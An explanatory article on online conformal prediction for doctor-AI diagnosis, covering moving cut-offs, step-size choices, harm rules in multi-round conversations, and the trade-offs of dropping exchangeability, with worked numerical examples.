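The machine drops four of the ten true diagnoses, eight times the target rate, without violating the guarantee. A cut-off fixed at 0.80 would have dropped all six of the long shots, and would have kept dropping similar ones for as long as she used her new strategy.

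The machine never has to make up for the excess errors. If the scores of her listed truths now require a cut-off of 0.95, then b will hover around 0.95, and by line 2 of the proof the excess will stay at about three errors. Three errors are 30% of ten cases but 1% of 300. A permanent change in her behaviour therefore adds a fixed number of errors, and the error rate recovers as that number is spread over more cases. A doctor who changes her strategy every week would cause excess errors each time, but the total excess could never pass the limit, since the cut-off has to come down before it can rise again.

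In Noorani and colleagues' simulations, these moving cut-offs stayed close to their targets on the streams where frozen ones drifted away from them. In the noise test, the researchers tuned the frozen cut-offs on the least distorted images, then ran a stream whose noise fell from the heaviest of the four levels to the second lightest.

The proof already guarantees that the error rates approach their targets, so the set sizes are more informative. Noorani and colleagues also ran a machine-only version, tuned to the same overall coverage, and its sets were larger than those built on the human lists. The human lists alone had lower coverage. They found the same pattern with the synthetic patients ordered by age, and in a numerical task that involved predicting communities' violent crime rates from census-type data. They simulated the "expert" in that task by adding random noise to the true crime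 rate and drawing an interval around the result.

The plots show running averages from the start of the stream, which smooth out runs of errors. After 1,000 cases, ten dropped diagnoses in a row change the average by only about one percentage point.

### What the proof needs

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, and the hospital may even replace the model between cases. It does require that somebody observe each error afterwards, that the machine be able to prevent the error on its own by raising its cut-off, and that the cut-off stay within bounds.

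The hospital needs both the true diagnosis and the doctor's original list to observe an error, because the list determines which cut-off to move. If she edits her list after seeing the machine's set and the system stores only the edited version, the system updates the wrong cut-off.

The guarantee holds whatever the doctor does because the machine can prevent the errors being counted. When b is 1 or more, the machine keeps everything on her list, so no list she writes can make it drop a true diagnosis. But if the hospital counts her wrong final diagnoses as the errors, the machine can't always prevent them. Suppose she ignores the machine and gets 10% of patients wrong, and the hospital applies the same update with a 5% target. The cut-off then rises by an average of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 per patient. It passes 1 after at most about 400 patients, when the sets already contain every disease,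 and keeps rising without affecting her error rate.

The bounds depend on the scores having a maximum. Noorani and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1, a range that holds automatically when the score is one minus a probability. In a numerical task, the score might instead be the distance between a guess and the truth, which has no natural maximum. An adversary could then supply a series of cases that each score just above the current cut-off, so that every case would be an error and the cut-off would rise forever. Noorani and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores and clipping them at a maximum. Gibbs and Candès avoid the problem by adjusting a percentage instead of a score cut-off, with the rule that a percentage below zero produces the full set.

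The argument works even without strict bounds on the cut-off. By line 2, the excess error rate is the distance the cut-off has moved divided by ηN, which shrinks to zero as long as the cut-off grows more slowly than the number of cases. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) proves a general version of this for gradient descent, the standard method of improving a setting by small steps. The updates here are a special case of gradient descent.

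Noorani and colleagues' guarantee bounds the harm rate from below as well as above, keeping it near 5%. Even if the model is good enough for the machine to keep every correct answer on her list while pruning the rest, b falls until the machine drops some correct answers, because any cut-off below 0 removes her whole list. A hospital might well prefer fewer errors to slightly shorter lists. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) change the rule so that whenever the cut-off is below 0, the next update raises it whether or not an error has occurred. The hospital may then return a sensible set instead of an empty one. This change removes the lower bound on the error rate but keeps the upper one.

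### How large should the steps be?

The step size is in the denominator of the bound, which seems to favour large steps. With ε = 0.05, the bound allows up to 201 excess errors for a step size of 0.005, 21 for 0.05 and three for 0.5.

With a value of 0.5, the long-run error rate is right, but what a patient's set contains depends heavily on how recently the machine dropped another patient's true diagnosis. One such error raises a cut-off of 0.80 to 1.275, and the machine keeps the doctor's entire list for the next twelve cases, however absurd some of her suggestions are. The cut-off falls by 0.025 per case, and the machine then prunes more and more severely until it drops another true diagnosis.

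A smaller step size makes the prediction sets steadier but weakens the guarantee. With the step size of 0.005 and the 10% target error rate that Gibbs and Candès used for share prices, their bound on the gap between the average error rate and the target is about 181/T after T trading days. After 500 trading days, or about two years, the error rate could still be 36 percentage points off target. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 18,100 trading days, or some 70 years. The coverage they observed was far better than the bound guarantees, so the bound is a poor guide to how the method performs on ordinary data.

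They also show that the bound is hard to improve without further assumptions. Even in a simplified version with no random noise and one fixed ideal working level, the average error rate misses its target by roughly the distance from the starting level to the ideal one, divided by the product of the step size and T. A hospital can't shorten that distance unless it knows something about where to start.

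The machine can often start with the cut-off from its old cases, which is reasonable even if the doctor's habits have begun to change. It can also start cautiously, with b(1) = 1. At the usual step size of 0.05, it can then never be more than 0.95 errors above the target, because the cut-off has almost no room to rise. But it will prune very little at first, since it takes 80 kept diagnoses in a row to bring the cut-off down to 0.80.

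Gibbs and Candès work out, for a more regular setting, how the step size should depend on the speed of change. Their bound on the error at a given moment is smallest when the step size is proportional to the square root of the change in the ideal level from one case to the next. If one doctor's habits change four times as fast as another's, her system should take steps twice as large. Nobody observes the ideal level, so Gibbs and Candès offer this as support for the intuition that faster change calls for larger steps, not as a rule for setting the step size. In their tests, steps larger than 0.005 also protected against shifts, but with very small steps the method behaved much like the fixed version.

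### Steps that shrink

Constant step sizes have a drawback even when nobody's behaviour changes. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) consider independent draws from one distribution with a fixed model. They prove that, if the step size is constant and the target is a rational number, the cut-off will infinitely often be so low that the set can't contain the truth, and infinitely often so high that the set must contain it.

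The reason is that an endless stream eventually contains every possible run of unlucky cases, and a long enough run of errors pushes the cut-off above 1. The run can be short. With a step size of 0.05, a single drop takes b past 1 if it is already at 0.96. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in a stream of realistic length.

Angelopoulos and colleagues address this by shrinking the steps over time. They use a step size of t^(−0.6) for case t, so the first step is 1, the hundredth about 0.06 and the ten-thousandth about 0.004. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and only one cut-off gives the target coverage, the cut-off settles at that value. If the scores are also continuously distributed, coverage approaches the target for each new case, not only on average over past ones. For the cut-off to converge, the step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that it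 can reach the right value from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the random jitter dies away.

A version of the telescoping proof still works for arbitrary sequences. If the steps never grow and scores lie between 0 and 1, the error rate after T cases is within (1 + η(1))/(η(T) × T) of its target, where η(t) is the step size for case t. With steps of t^(−0.6), this bound is 2/T^0.4, or about 10 percentage points after 2,000 cases. With constant steps of 0.05, it is about 1 percentage point after the same number of cases.

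They compared constant and shrinking steps on 45,312 hourly measurements of electricity demand in New South Wales, using half as the stream and the other half to estimate the true coverage at each moment. They did the same with 50,000 shuffled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The target coverage was 90%. In both experiments, the long-run averages were indistinguishable, but coverage at each moment varied widely with constant steps and stayed near 90% with shrinking ones.

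Constant steps looked better over windows of 1,000 cases, because coverage stayed closer to 90% than it did with shrinking steps. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. After a few misses in a row, the cut-off rises so far that the next set includes every possible answer, which guarantees a hit and brings the recent average back toward 90%. A hospital that judged its system by monthly coverage could therefore prefer the version with the more erratic sets.

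A doctor who changes late is a bigger problem for shrinking steps. Suppose she adopts the strategy from the table after 10,000 cases, and the cut-off has to climb from 0.80 to 0.95. The climb takes three excess errors with a constant step size of 0.05, but about 38 with steps of about 0.004. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow the steps to grow again. A hospital could let them shrink while little changes and reset them to a larger size when it updates the model or rotates its staff. Each reset loosens the worst-case bound, but the long-run guarantee still holds if the resets become a vanishing share of the cases and the steps don't get too small.

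If step sizes shrink as cases accumulate, a system with two cut-offs also needs a rule for which cases to count. For methods that update only on selected cases, Humbert and colleagues tie the step size to the number of selected cases instead of the total. In the hospital, the cut-off for unlisted diagnoses moves only when the doctor misses. If she misses 100 of 2,000 patients, the step size would be about 0.01 based on all patients and about 0.06 based on her misses. The larger step makes more sense because only those 100 cases have contributed to this cut-off.

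Selection can also stop the updates permanently. Suppose the hospital issues a set only when it contains a single diagnosis, and updates the cut-off using only those patients. A run of errors may raise the cut-off so far that every set contains several diagnoses. No patient then qualifies, so the cut-off never changes again. Humbert and colleagues prove that any method with a worst-case bound and informative sets carries some risk of this. They suggest restarting the method with settings based on all the data so far.

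### When the machine can't prevent an error at once

A machine that returns sets of answers can always rule out an error on the next case by returning every possible answer. A robot moving through a crowd can't always prevent an error immediately, because it needs time to brake or turn. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) extends the telescoping argument to machines like this robot by relaxing the condition that the machine can prevent an error immediately.

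The machine has a single control setting λ, which runs from cautious to bold. After each step it incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and λ changes by η(ε − loss), where ε is now the target for the average loss. A loss above ε makes the machine more cautious, and a loss below ε makes it bolder. The new condition is that the machine must be eventually safe, meaning that there is a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the surroundings do.

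The proof hardly changes. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss after t steps is ε + (λ(1) − λ(t + 1))/(ηt), so the guarantee holds if λ can't fall without limit. Whenever it has spent K steps below λ_safe, the average loss over those steps was at most ε, and λ has ended up no lower than it began. It can therefore never be more than Kη below λ_safe, which gives

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

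If the machine starts one unit above the safe setting with η = 0.05, the margin is 21/t if it becomes safe in one step and 30/t if it needs ten steps. Slow reactions therefore add a fixed amount to the total excess loss and don't change the long-run average.

For prediction sets, a safe setting always exists because the machine can return the whole catalogue. For other decisions, Lekeufack and colleagues point out that someone has to use knowledge of the domain to establish that a safe setting exists. In one of their simulations, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and the controller adjusts the belt's speed. The robot fumbles a larger share of the items when the belt is faster and almost none when it is very slow, so a very slow belt is safe. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average failure rate stayed within its 5% target.

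Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a harder case, a robot that had to cross a busy area in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of aerial recordings of pedestrians. The controller adjusted how much weight the route planner gave to keeping away from people, with the aim of keeping the robot's average distance to the nearest person at two metres or more.

A planner that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds and collided with someone. One that always kept the greatest distance from them never arrived. The adaptive controller crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three larger of four step sizes, but at the smallest it reacted too slowly and hit someone. A planner that steered around prediction sets for the pedestrians' positions, calibrated by adaptive conformal inference, took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size.

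These are single runs through one scene, but they also show that the choice of loss matters a great deal, because a guarantee about average distance doesn't prevent collisions. In the run where the adaptive controller hit somebody, the average distance to the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target. The planner that ignored people also met the target, averaging 4.1 metres, but it came within 16 centimetres of someone.

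A loss that counted collisions would be closer to what people care about, but it is unclear whether a safe setting would then exist. When the prediction sets left the robot no free path, it had to stop, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it because they were recordings and couldn't step aside. Most real pedestrians would walk around a stationary robot, but a guarantee that relies on this makes an assumption about how people behave.

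## Does the guarantee survive a conversation of several rounds?

A doctor who discusses a case with the machine sees its first set before she writes her second list. If the machine drops pulmonary embolism in round 1, she may drop it too, or she may mention the patient's swollen calf and argue for keeping it. Moving cut-offs can still work here, because the telescoping proof holds for any sequence of lists. But once she has written four lists, it's less obvious what counts as dropping a true diagnosis that she "had". The published guarantee for conversations also measures errors against a different total, which can make it much weaker than it looks.

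### Why old conversations can't set a new cut-off

Suppose the hospital has recorded 200 conversations, all with a cut-off of 0.95 for listed diagnoses, and wants to know what would happen at 0.85. In one of them, she listed an embolism with a score of 0.90, the machine kept it, and she listed it again in round 2. At 0.85 the machine would have dropped it, and the hospital can't tell from the record what she would have written next.

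The 200 conversations still show how often the machine makes errors at a cut-off of 0.95. But calibration means comparing cut-offs, and here each cut-off produces its own data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, express this by making the data distribution a function of the cut-off. If D(b) is the distribution of conversations when the cut-off is b, the hospital needs the error rate of cut-off 0.85 under D(0.85), but its sample comes from D(0.95).

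The same problem occurs with machines alone. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a cut-off calibrated under one control policy is valid only for that policy, because the next one produces different trajectories. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), tests on robot movements had a coverage target of 90%, but coverage fell to 55.0% under the largest of three shifts away from the calibration data. Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the new ones brought it back to 90.9%.

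*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts such reweighting, which uses knowledge of the change, with online methods that react after the change happens. To reweight conversations, the hospital would need a model of the doctor that gives the probability of the doctor writing each list after each possible machine set.

Li and colleagues need less than a full model. Their method starts at a cut-off so cautious that errors are impossible and lowers it in stages, collecting fresh data at each one. Suppose the hospital starts at 1 and tolerates an error rate of 10%. It replays the conversations recorded at 1 as if the cut-off had been 0.90 and finds errors in 3% of them. It adds 2 percentage points for sampling error and 5 in case the doctor reacts to the change. The total is 10%, so the hospital may move to 0.90 and start recording again. The 2-point margin requires about 6,600 conversations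 per stage if the hospital uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, and accepts a 1% risk of being wrong each time.

The 5 points come from assuming that the error rate shifts by at most half a point for every 0.01 change in the cut-off. Li and colleagues suggest estimating such a limit from knowledge of the field. The hospital still doesn't model the doctor's reasoning, but it has to assume that she doesn't react too strongly to a new cut-off and that she will react to the same cut-off in the same way next month. In their 2026 paper, Noorani and colleagues call calibration on old data infeasible for conversations and work entirely online, which avoids both assumptions.

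### The protocol

In the protocol, the doctor and the machine take turns sending sets and messages until she decides to stop, so the machine has no information about whether the current round is the last. The hospital learns the true diagnosis after the conversation.

The algorithm controls only the machine's sets. The messages on both sides may contain anything, and an ordinary language model can write the machine's messages. Messages affect the sets through the nonconformity score, which depends on the whole transcript so far. If the doctor mentions a swollen calf, the score for an embolism might fall from 0.90 to 0.80, which may be enough to include it in the set.

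The guarantee does not cover the machine's messages. The machine's set could include the correct diagnosis, an embolism, while its message gives reasons against it. If she then gives up that diagnosis, the algorithm has still made no error in that round.

### Three definitions of harm in one conversation

Counterfactual harm has an obvious definition when the doctor gives only one list. For conversations with several lists, Noorani and colleagues let the user choose a rule, which is a yes/no function of a candidate diagnosis, the doctor's lists and the round number. Whenever the rule gives "yes" for the true diagnosis, the machine's set in that round must contain that diagnosis. A conversation counts as harmful if the set omits it in at least one such round.

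They give three examples of harm rules. The first requires the machine to keep a true diagnosis that is on her current list, the second one that was on both of her last two lists, and the third one that has been on any of her lists so far. The complementarity rule in their experiments applies only to the final round, where the machine's set must contain the true diagnosis if her list does not.

Suppose the patient has a pulmonary embolism, and the machine uses the current-list rule with a cut-off of 0.85 for diagnoses on the doctor's list and 0.70 for the rest. In round 1 the doctor lists pneumonia and embolism. In round 2 she repeats the list and mentions the patient's swollen calf. Then the patient remembers a fall that would explain the swelling, so the doctor replaces embolism with bronchitis and keeps that list until she stops.

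| Round | Embolism on her list? | Its score | Cut-off | In the machine's set? | Current list | Last two lists | Any list so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.85 | no | error | – | error |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.85 | yes | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | no | 0.88 | 0.70 | no | – | – | error |
| 4 | no | 0.88 | 0.70 | no | – | – | error |

The last three columns apply the three harm rules to the same transcript, with a dash where a rule requires nothing. The conversation is harmful under the current-list rule because of round 1, but harmless under the two-list rule because the machine kept the embolism the only time she insisted on it. It breaks the any-list rule three times but is counted as harmful only once. It also contains a complementarity error, because neither her final list nor the machine's final set includes the embolism.

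If the machine had kept the embolism in round 1, harm would have counted only under the any-list rule. This rule also covers cases where the machine's message leads her to drop a correct diagnosis. Under the current-list rule, the machine no longer has to protect the diagnosis once she removes it from her list, even if she did so on the machine's advice.

On any given transcript, an error under the two-list rule is also an error under the current-list rule, and an error under the current-list rule is also an error under the any-list rule. A 5% target is therefore hardest to meet under the any-list rule, which will usually require longer sets. Longer conversations also make the target harder to meet. If the machine had an independent 2% chance of dropping her correct diagnosis in each round, a four-round conversation would be harmful 7.8% of the time.

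The choice of rule also changes the sets. For each candidate diagnosis, the algorithm adds up the cut-offs of the rules that currently apply to it. Under the any-list rule, both cut-offs would apply to the embolism in round 3, because she listed it earlier and doesn't list it now. Its total would be 0.85 + 0.70 = 1.55, so the machine would have to include it. A diagnosis she has withdrawn would then be better protected from exclusion than one she still believes in, which the hospital probably did not intend.

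The two-list rule creates the opposite problem. In round 1, no diagnosis has been on two lists yet, and the complementarity rule covers only diagnoses missing from her list. Neither rule covers pneumonia or embolism, so their cut-off is zero and the machine deletes both unless the model is certain of one of them. A hospital that wants the two-list rule needs a complementarity rule that also covers newly listed diagnoses.

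### Following a rule before the conversation ends

Rules may depend on the whole conversation, including which round was the last. The hospital can check them afterwards, but the machine has to issue its set in round 2 before it is clear whether there will be a round 3. The algorithm therefore applies each rule as if the current round were the final one. Noorani and colleagues call this the rule's online activation.

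The guarantee requires a condition, Assumption 5.1, on how the two versions relate. If the complete transcript shows that the machine had to include a diagnosis in round r, then the online activation must already have required it in that round. Later rounds may cancel a requirement on the machine but must not add one retroactively.

The machine can satisfy the complementarity rule for the final round by treating every round as possibly the last. In each round, it applies the complementarity cut-off to the diagnoses missing from the doctor's list. Only the actual last round counts in the end, so the machine may have added diagnoses in earlier rounds that the rule did not require.

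Another rule could require the machine to include the true diagnosis in every round if the doctor lists it in any round, even a later one. Suppose the true diagnosis is embolism, and she lists pneumonia and bronchitis in round 1 and adds embolism in round 2. The complete transcript shows that the machine should have included embolism in round 1, but nothing in that round activated the harm rule for it.

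With this rule the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose both cut-offs start at zero, as in the theorem, and the doctor always leaves the true diagnosis off her first list but includes it in her second and final one. Her final list always contains the true diagnosis, so there are no complementarity errors and the cut-off for unlisted diagnoses stays at zero. The machine therefore omits the true diagnosis in round 1 of every conversation, unless the model gives it a probability of 1. Every conversation then counts as harmful, against a target of 5%. The harm cut-off keeps rising, but that doesn't help because this cut-off doesn't apply to the true diagnosis until round 2.

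Noorani and colleagues state that all the rules they discuss satisfy the assumption. The three harm rules in the table do, but a rule about "whether the human ever included a label across the entire dialogue", which they also mention, breaks it if applied to every round. Such a rule satisfies the assumption if it applies only to the last round, when all her lists are available.

### What the theorem adds to the single-round proof

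Let b be the cut-off for the harm rule and a the cut-off for the complementarity rule. After a conversation with a harm error, b rises by η(1 − ε). After any other conversation it falls by ηε, but never below zero. The cut-off a moves in the same way, with δ as the target for complementarity errors. If both start at zero and the rules satisfy Assumption 5.1, Theorem 5.2 of the 2026 paper states that after any number T of conversations

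share of conversations with a harm error ≤ ε + (1 + η)/(ηT),

and likewise for complementarity errors with δ in place of ε. With a step size of 0.05, the last term is 21/T, about the same margin as in the single-round case.

The proof uses the telescoping argument, but sums over conversations instead of lists. The machine keeps both cut-offs fixed during a conversation and updates them only after the hospital learns the true diagnosis, so T conversations produce T updates, however many rounds each one lasts. The sum contains no term for what the doctor does between rounds.

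Second, a single value of b has to prevent errors in every round. When b is at least 1, the machine includes every diagnosis that the harm rule currently applies to. By Assumption 5.1, this covers every round that the hospital will later check, so the conversation can't contain a harm error and b always stays below 1 + η.

The last change is the floor at zero, which the algorithm needs because it adds cut-offs together. Without it, a could fall to −0.10 while b stood at 1.02. A diagnosis to which both rules apply would then have a cut-off of 0.92, and the machine could drop it even though b is above 1. Because the floor sometimes stops b from falling, the movement of b gives only an upper limit on the number of excess errors, rather than the exact number it gives in the single-round algorithm.

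Starting b at zero is convenient for the proof but bad for the first patients. The machine's sets start out nearly empty, and with ε = 0.05 it takes 20 harmful conversations to bring b up to 0.95. As in the single-round case, starting b at 1 limits the excess to at most one error, so a hospital would have little reason to start at zero.

### Five per cent of which conversations?

Noorani and colleagues introduce harm as a conditional idea, in which the machine should include the truth if the doctor had it. In the theorem, however, the harm rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, including those in which the doctor never had the truth and harm was impossible. The difference is small for a doctor whose lists usually contain the truth. If she has it in 80% of conversations, a harm rate of 5% across all conversations is about 6% of those in which harm was possible.

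If she has the truth in only 10% of conversations, the 5% bound lets the machine drop it in half of that 10%. A doctor who consults the machine only about patients who baffle her could easily be in this position. Noorani and colleagues write in the paper's lay summary that the AI "should never push a person to abandon a correct judgment", but the theorem would allow it to do so in half the conversations where this doctor has the truth.

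The algorithm also moves towards this limit. Suppose that in 100 conversations she has the correct diagnosis ten times, and the machine drops it in 5% of those ten, or 0.5 conversations on average. Conversations in which she never had the correct diagnosis also lower b, so over the 100 conversations b falls by 0.05 × (5 − 0.5), or about 0.22. If nothing else changes, b keeps falling until the machine drops about five of her ten correct diagnoses.

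If her list includes the correct answer in only 3% of conversations, the machine can remove that answer every time and still meet the target. The cut-off then falls to around zero, and the machine removes nearly everything she lists.

Complementarity has the same weakness. With δ = 0.3, the machine may now fail to recover the truth in 30% of all conversations, rather than 30% of those in which the doctor misses it. If her final list lacks the truth in only 20% of conversations, the machine can meet this limit without recovering anything. To make the machine recover 70% of the truths she misses, the hospital would have to set δ to 0.06.

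The 2025 single-round algorithm of Noorani and colleagues avoids the problem by updating b only when the doctor's list contains the true diagnosis. The hospital can do the same for conversations by updating b only after those in which the harm rule applied to the true diagnosis in at least one round. If there are N such conversations, the same proof with N in place of T shows that the share of them with a harm error is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηN).

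This conditional bound is slow to become useful when such conversations are rare. The table shows the maximum number of harmful conversations that each version allows in the first 1,000, with ε and η both at 0.05 and b starting at zero. The percentages are out of the conversations in which the harm rule applied to the truth.

| Conversations in which the rule applied | Limit when b moves every time | Limit when b moves only after these |
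|---|---|---|
| 800 | 71 (9%) | 61 (8%) |
| 100 | 71 (71%) | 26 (26%) |
| 30 | 30 (100%) | 22 (73%) |

More data improve the conditional version far more than the published one. After 10,000 conversations, including 1,000 in which the truth was on one of her lists, the conditional version allows errors in 7% of those 1,000, while the published version still allows them in 52%.

The hospital could instead keep the published algorithm and choose a smaller ε. If the doctor has the correct diagnosis in 10% of conversations, ε = 0.005 gives the same limit of 26 errors in the first 1,000. But the hospital would need to know that rate in advance, and the doctor can change it. If the rate fell to 2%, the same ε would in the long run let the machine drop a quarter of her correct diagnoses.

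Even the conditional version can be misleading in a conversation, because the machine affects how often her list includes the correct diagnosis. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations she lists the correct diagnosis unprompted in 100, and in another 300 she adds it after seeing it in the machine's set. Under the current-list rule, all 400 count. A 5% limit then allows 20 harmful conversations, even before the margin, and all 20 could be among the 100 in which she listed the diagnosis unprompted.

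The hospital can prevent this with a harm rule that depends only on her first list. If the correct diagnosis is on that list, the machine must include it in every round. The rule satisfies Assumption 5.1 because she writes her first list before the machine outputs anything about the patient. The rule does not protect a correct diagnosis that she reaches on her own in round 2.

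## What is given up when exchangeability is dropped?

With 99 exchangeable cases, the hospital can make a statement about tomorrow's patient. If it uses a moving cut-off instead, the statement covers only the patients it has already treated, but it holds however the doctor behaves.

### A probability for the next patient, or a count of past errors

Let e(t) be 1 if the machine's set for patient t misses the true diagnosis and 0 if it contains it. With a 10% target and exchangeable cases, split conformal prediction guarantees

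P(e(t) = 1) ≤ 0.1

for the next patient. A moving cut-off with step size η instead guarantees, for every sequence of cases and every T,

|(e(1) + … + e(T))/T − 0.1| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηT).

With η = 0.05 the right-hand side is 21/T.

In one respect, a guarantee on the number of errors is stronger than one on each patient's risk. If 1,000 patients each had an independent 10% risk of an error, the number of errors would fall between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time, but could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. The moving cut-off always keeps it between 79 and 121. However, we can't infer from this how likely an error is for patient 1,001.

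If cases can be arbitrary, no useful method can guarantee that its prediction set contains the true outcome with a given probability. Srinivas (2025) explains why in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*. Suppose the next diagnosis could be any of 500 diseases, whatever happened before. To contain the true diagnosis with 90% probability whichever disease it is, the set must include each disease with at least 90% probability, so it must contain at least 450 diseases on average. Choosing 450 diseases at random, without using any information about the patient, gives the same guarantee.

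### What an average can hide

With exchangeable cases, the hospital had a 90% probability for a patient who arrives at random tomorrow, but not for any particular person. Jessica's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, lists the belief that conformal prediction gives "individualized uncertainty" as a misconception. Without exchangeability, the hospital loses the 90% for tomorrow's random patient as well, because tomorrow's risk depends on where the cut-off stands and on what the doctor has just started doing.

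Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe the difference as one between the gap of an average and the average of the gaps. Suppose the target risk of an error is 10%, and half the patients have no risk while the other half have a 20% risk. The average risk equals the target, so the gap of the average is zero, but each patient's risk is 10 percentage points away from the target, so the average of the gaps is 10 points.

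As with marginal coverage, the errors can also fall mainly on one group, such as the patients over 80.

Errors can also cluster in a short period. Suppose the cut-off b for diagnoses on the doctor's list is 0.80, the target for dropped truths is 5%, and the step size is 0.05, counting only patients whose true diagnosis she listed. The next 320 patients have diagnoses so obvious that the model gives them scores of practically zero, so the machine keeps them all and b falls to 0. The true diagnoses of the following 20 patients each score 0.95. The machine drops all 20, because b has only climbed to 0.9025 when the last of them arrives. Over the 340 patients, the machine has dropped 5.9% of the truths, which is close to the target even though every error fell on the last 20 patients.

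### Empty ways to meet the target

The online bounds limit error rates but not the size of the sets, so a machine that returns the entire catalogue of diseases satisfies every upper limit on errors. Noorani and colleagues exclude this solution only in their single-round problem, where they minimise set size.

Requiring the error rate to stay close to 10% from below as well as above does not help much. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that ignores the data. Applied to the hospital, it gives nine patients the full catalogue and the tenth an empty list, then starts again. Coverage is exactly 90% after every ten patients, for any doctor and any sequence of diseases, because only the empty list misses. The error count is never more than 0.9 away from its target, whereas the moving cut-off's may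 be off by up to 21, so this useless method is the better one if judged by long-run coverage alone.

The small sets in Noorani and colleagues' experiments are evidence only about the few datasets tested, because the theorem would still hold if the sets were too large to be useful.

### Labels instead of calibrated probabilities

Without exchangeability, the hospital also needs more labels, which here are confirmed diagnoses. Split conformal prediction needs 99 of them once, and could then run for years without another. A moving cut-off needs the true diagnosis of every patient it counts. If the hospital stops confirming diagnoses after 2,000 patients, the guarantee still covers those 2,000, but nobody after them.

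In return, neither the doctor nor the model has to supply calibrated probabilities. (Split conformal prediction doesn't need them either, so this advantage is over Bayesian and agreement-based methods.)

Requiring calibrated probabilities would not exclude empty methods, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). In their setting, a forecaster states a probability of rain every day and must pass a calibration test. For example, it should rain on about 40% of the days with a 40% forecast. They proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run on any sequence of days.

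The forecaster must choose the forecasts partly at random. An adversary who could predict each forecast exactly could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every day with a 40% forecast would be wet. The forecaster can prevent this by picking at random between nearby forecasts, such as 40% and 41%, with odds that depend on the errors so far, as long as the adversary must choose the weather before the forecast is drawn.

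Coverage is an easier test than calibration because a method can pass it without randomness. The machine can guarantee a hit by offering the full catalogue or a miss by offering an empty list, whereas a forecaster can't control whether it rains. Passing either test in the long run therefore doesn't show that a method has used any information about the cases.

### The cost when nothing changes

Suppose the hospital uses a moving cut-off in case the doctor changes, but the doctor never does. The hospital could have had the probability statement all along, so what did it lose by using the moving cut-off?

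*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares methods with an ideal one whose risk of error is exactly 10% for every patient, given everything that happened before. It counts the patients for whom exactly one of the two methods' sets contains the truth. When cases are independent and come from one distribution, this count measures how far a method departs from the 10% risk.

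Even the ideal method would often violate a strict limit on the error count. Over 10,000 patients, its number of errors has a standard deviation of 30 by chance alone. A moving cut-off with a step size of 0.05 stays within 21 of the target, but the ideal method would fall outside that range nearly half the time. To always stay inside it, a method has to return sets that are too long or too short for some patients.

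Gui and colleagues describe the strictness of the limit by a number β between 0 and 1. After T cases, the error rate must be within κ/T^β of its target, where κ is a constant. Constant steps correspond to β = 1. They prove that the smallest achievable number of departures, in the worst case over distributions, grows in proportion to T^max(1/2, β). Learning the right cut-off from data already causes departures that grow like √T, so the limit raises the growth rate only when β is above 1/2.

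The method that reaches this optimum runs split conformal prediction on all past cases. It returns the full catalogue only if another miss would break the limit, and an empty set only if another hit would. With κ = 0.5, the error count after 10,000 cases may be off by 315 if β is 0.3, by 50 if β is 0.5 and by 8 if β is 0.7. In simulations with 500 runs of 250,000 cases, the method almost never had to intervene when β was 0.3. When β was 0.5 or 0.7, the loss from intervening grew roughly as predicted. Adjusting the cut-off in shrinking steps departed from the ideal more often under the same limits, because each new case moves the cut-off even when it is already right.

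For a hospital, β = 0.5 looks attractive because the margin on the error rate is then 0.5/√T, or 2.5 percentage points after 400 patients. Constant steps of 0.05 give a margin of about 5 points after the same number of patients, and their bound becomes tighter only after about 1,760 patients.

Suppose the doctor does change, and the cut-off from past cases now misses 30% of diagnoses. Once the method has reached its limit, it can hold the error rate near 10% only by giving about two patients in three the full catalogue. New cases do update the underlying cut-off, but slowly if it already rests on thousands of old ones. Gui and colleagues list informative sets under drift as an open question.

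### Regret, subgroups and set size

Most attempts to rule out empty methods add a second measure of performance. Bhatnagar and colleagues use regret, the difference between a method's total loss and that of the best fixed cut-off in hindsight. With a 10% target, the loss is 0.9 times the shortfall when the cut-off is too low to include the true diagnosis, and 0.1 times the surplus when it is higher than necessary.

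If every true diagnosis scores 0.5, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 has zero loss. The method that alternates between full and empty sets, with cut-offs of 1 and 0, has a loss of 0.05 for each full set and 0.45 for each empty one, or 0.09 per patient on average. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of patients and reaches 90 after 1,000. With a well-chosen step size, the regret of adaptive conformal inference grows only like √T, so a regret bound of that order rules out the alternating method. The bound doesn't imply coverage, though, which needs a separate proof.

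Total regret can be small even if a method does badly over a stretch of cases. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore run many moving cut-offs at once, each with a limited lifetime, and give more weight to those that have recently done well. They prove that the regret over every window of k cases is at most 15√(k(ln T + 1)) when scores lie between 0 and 1. This bound is very loose, since in the example above it is lower than the empty method's regret only for windows of nearly 400,000 cases or more.

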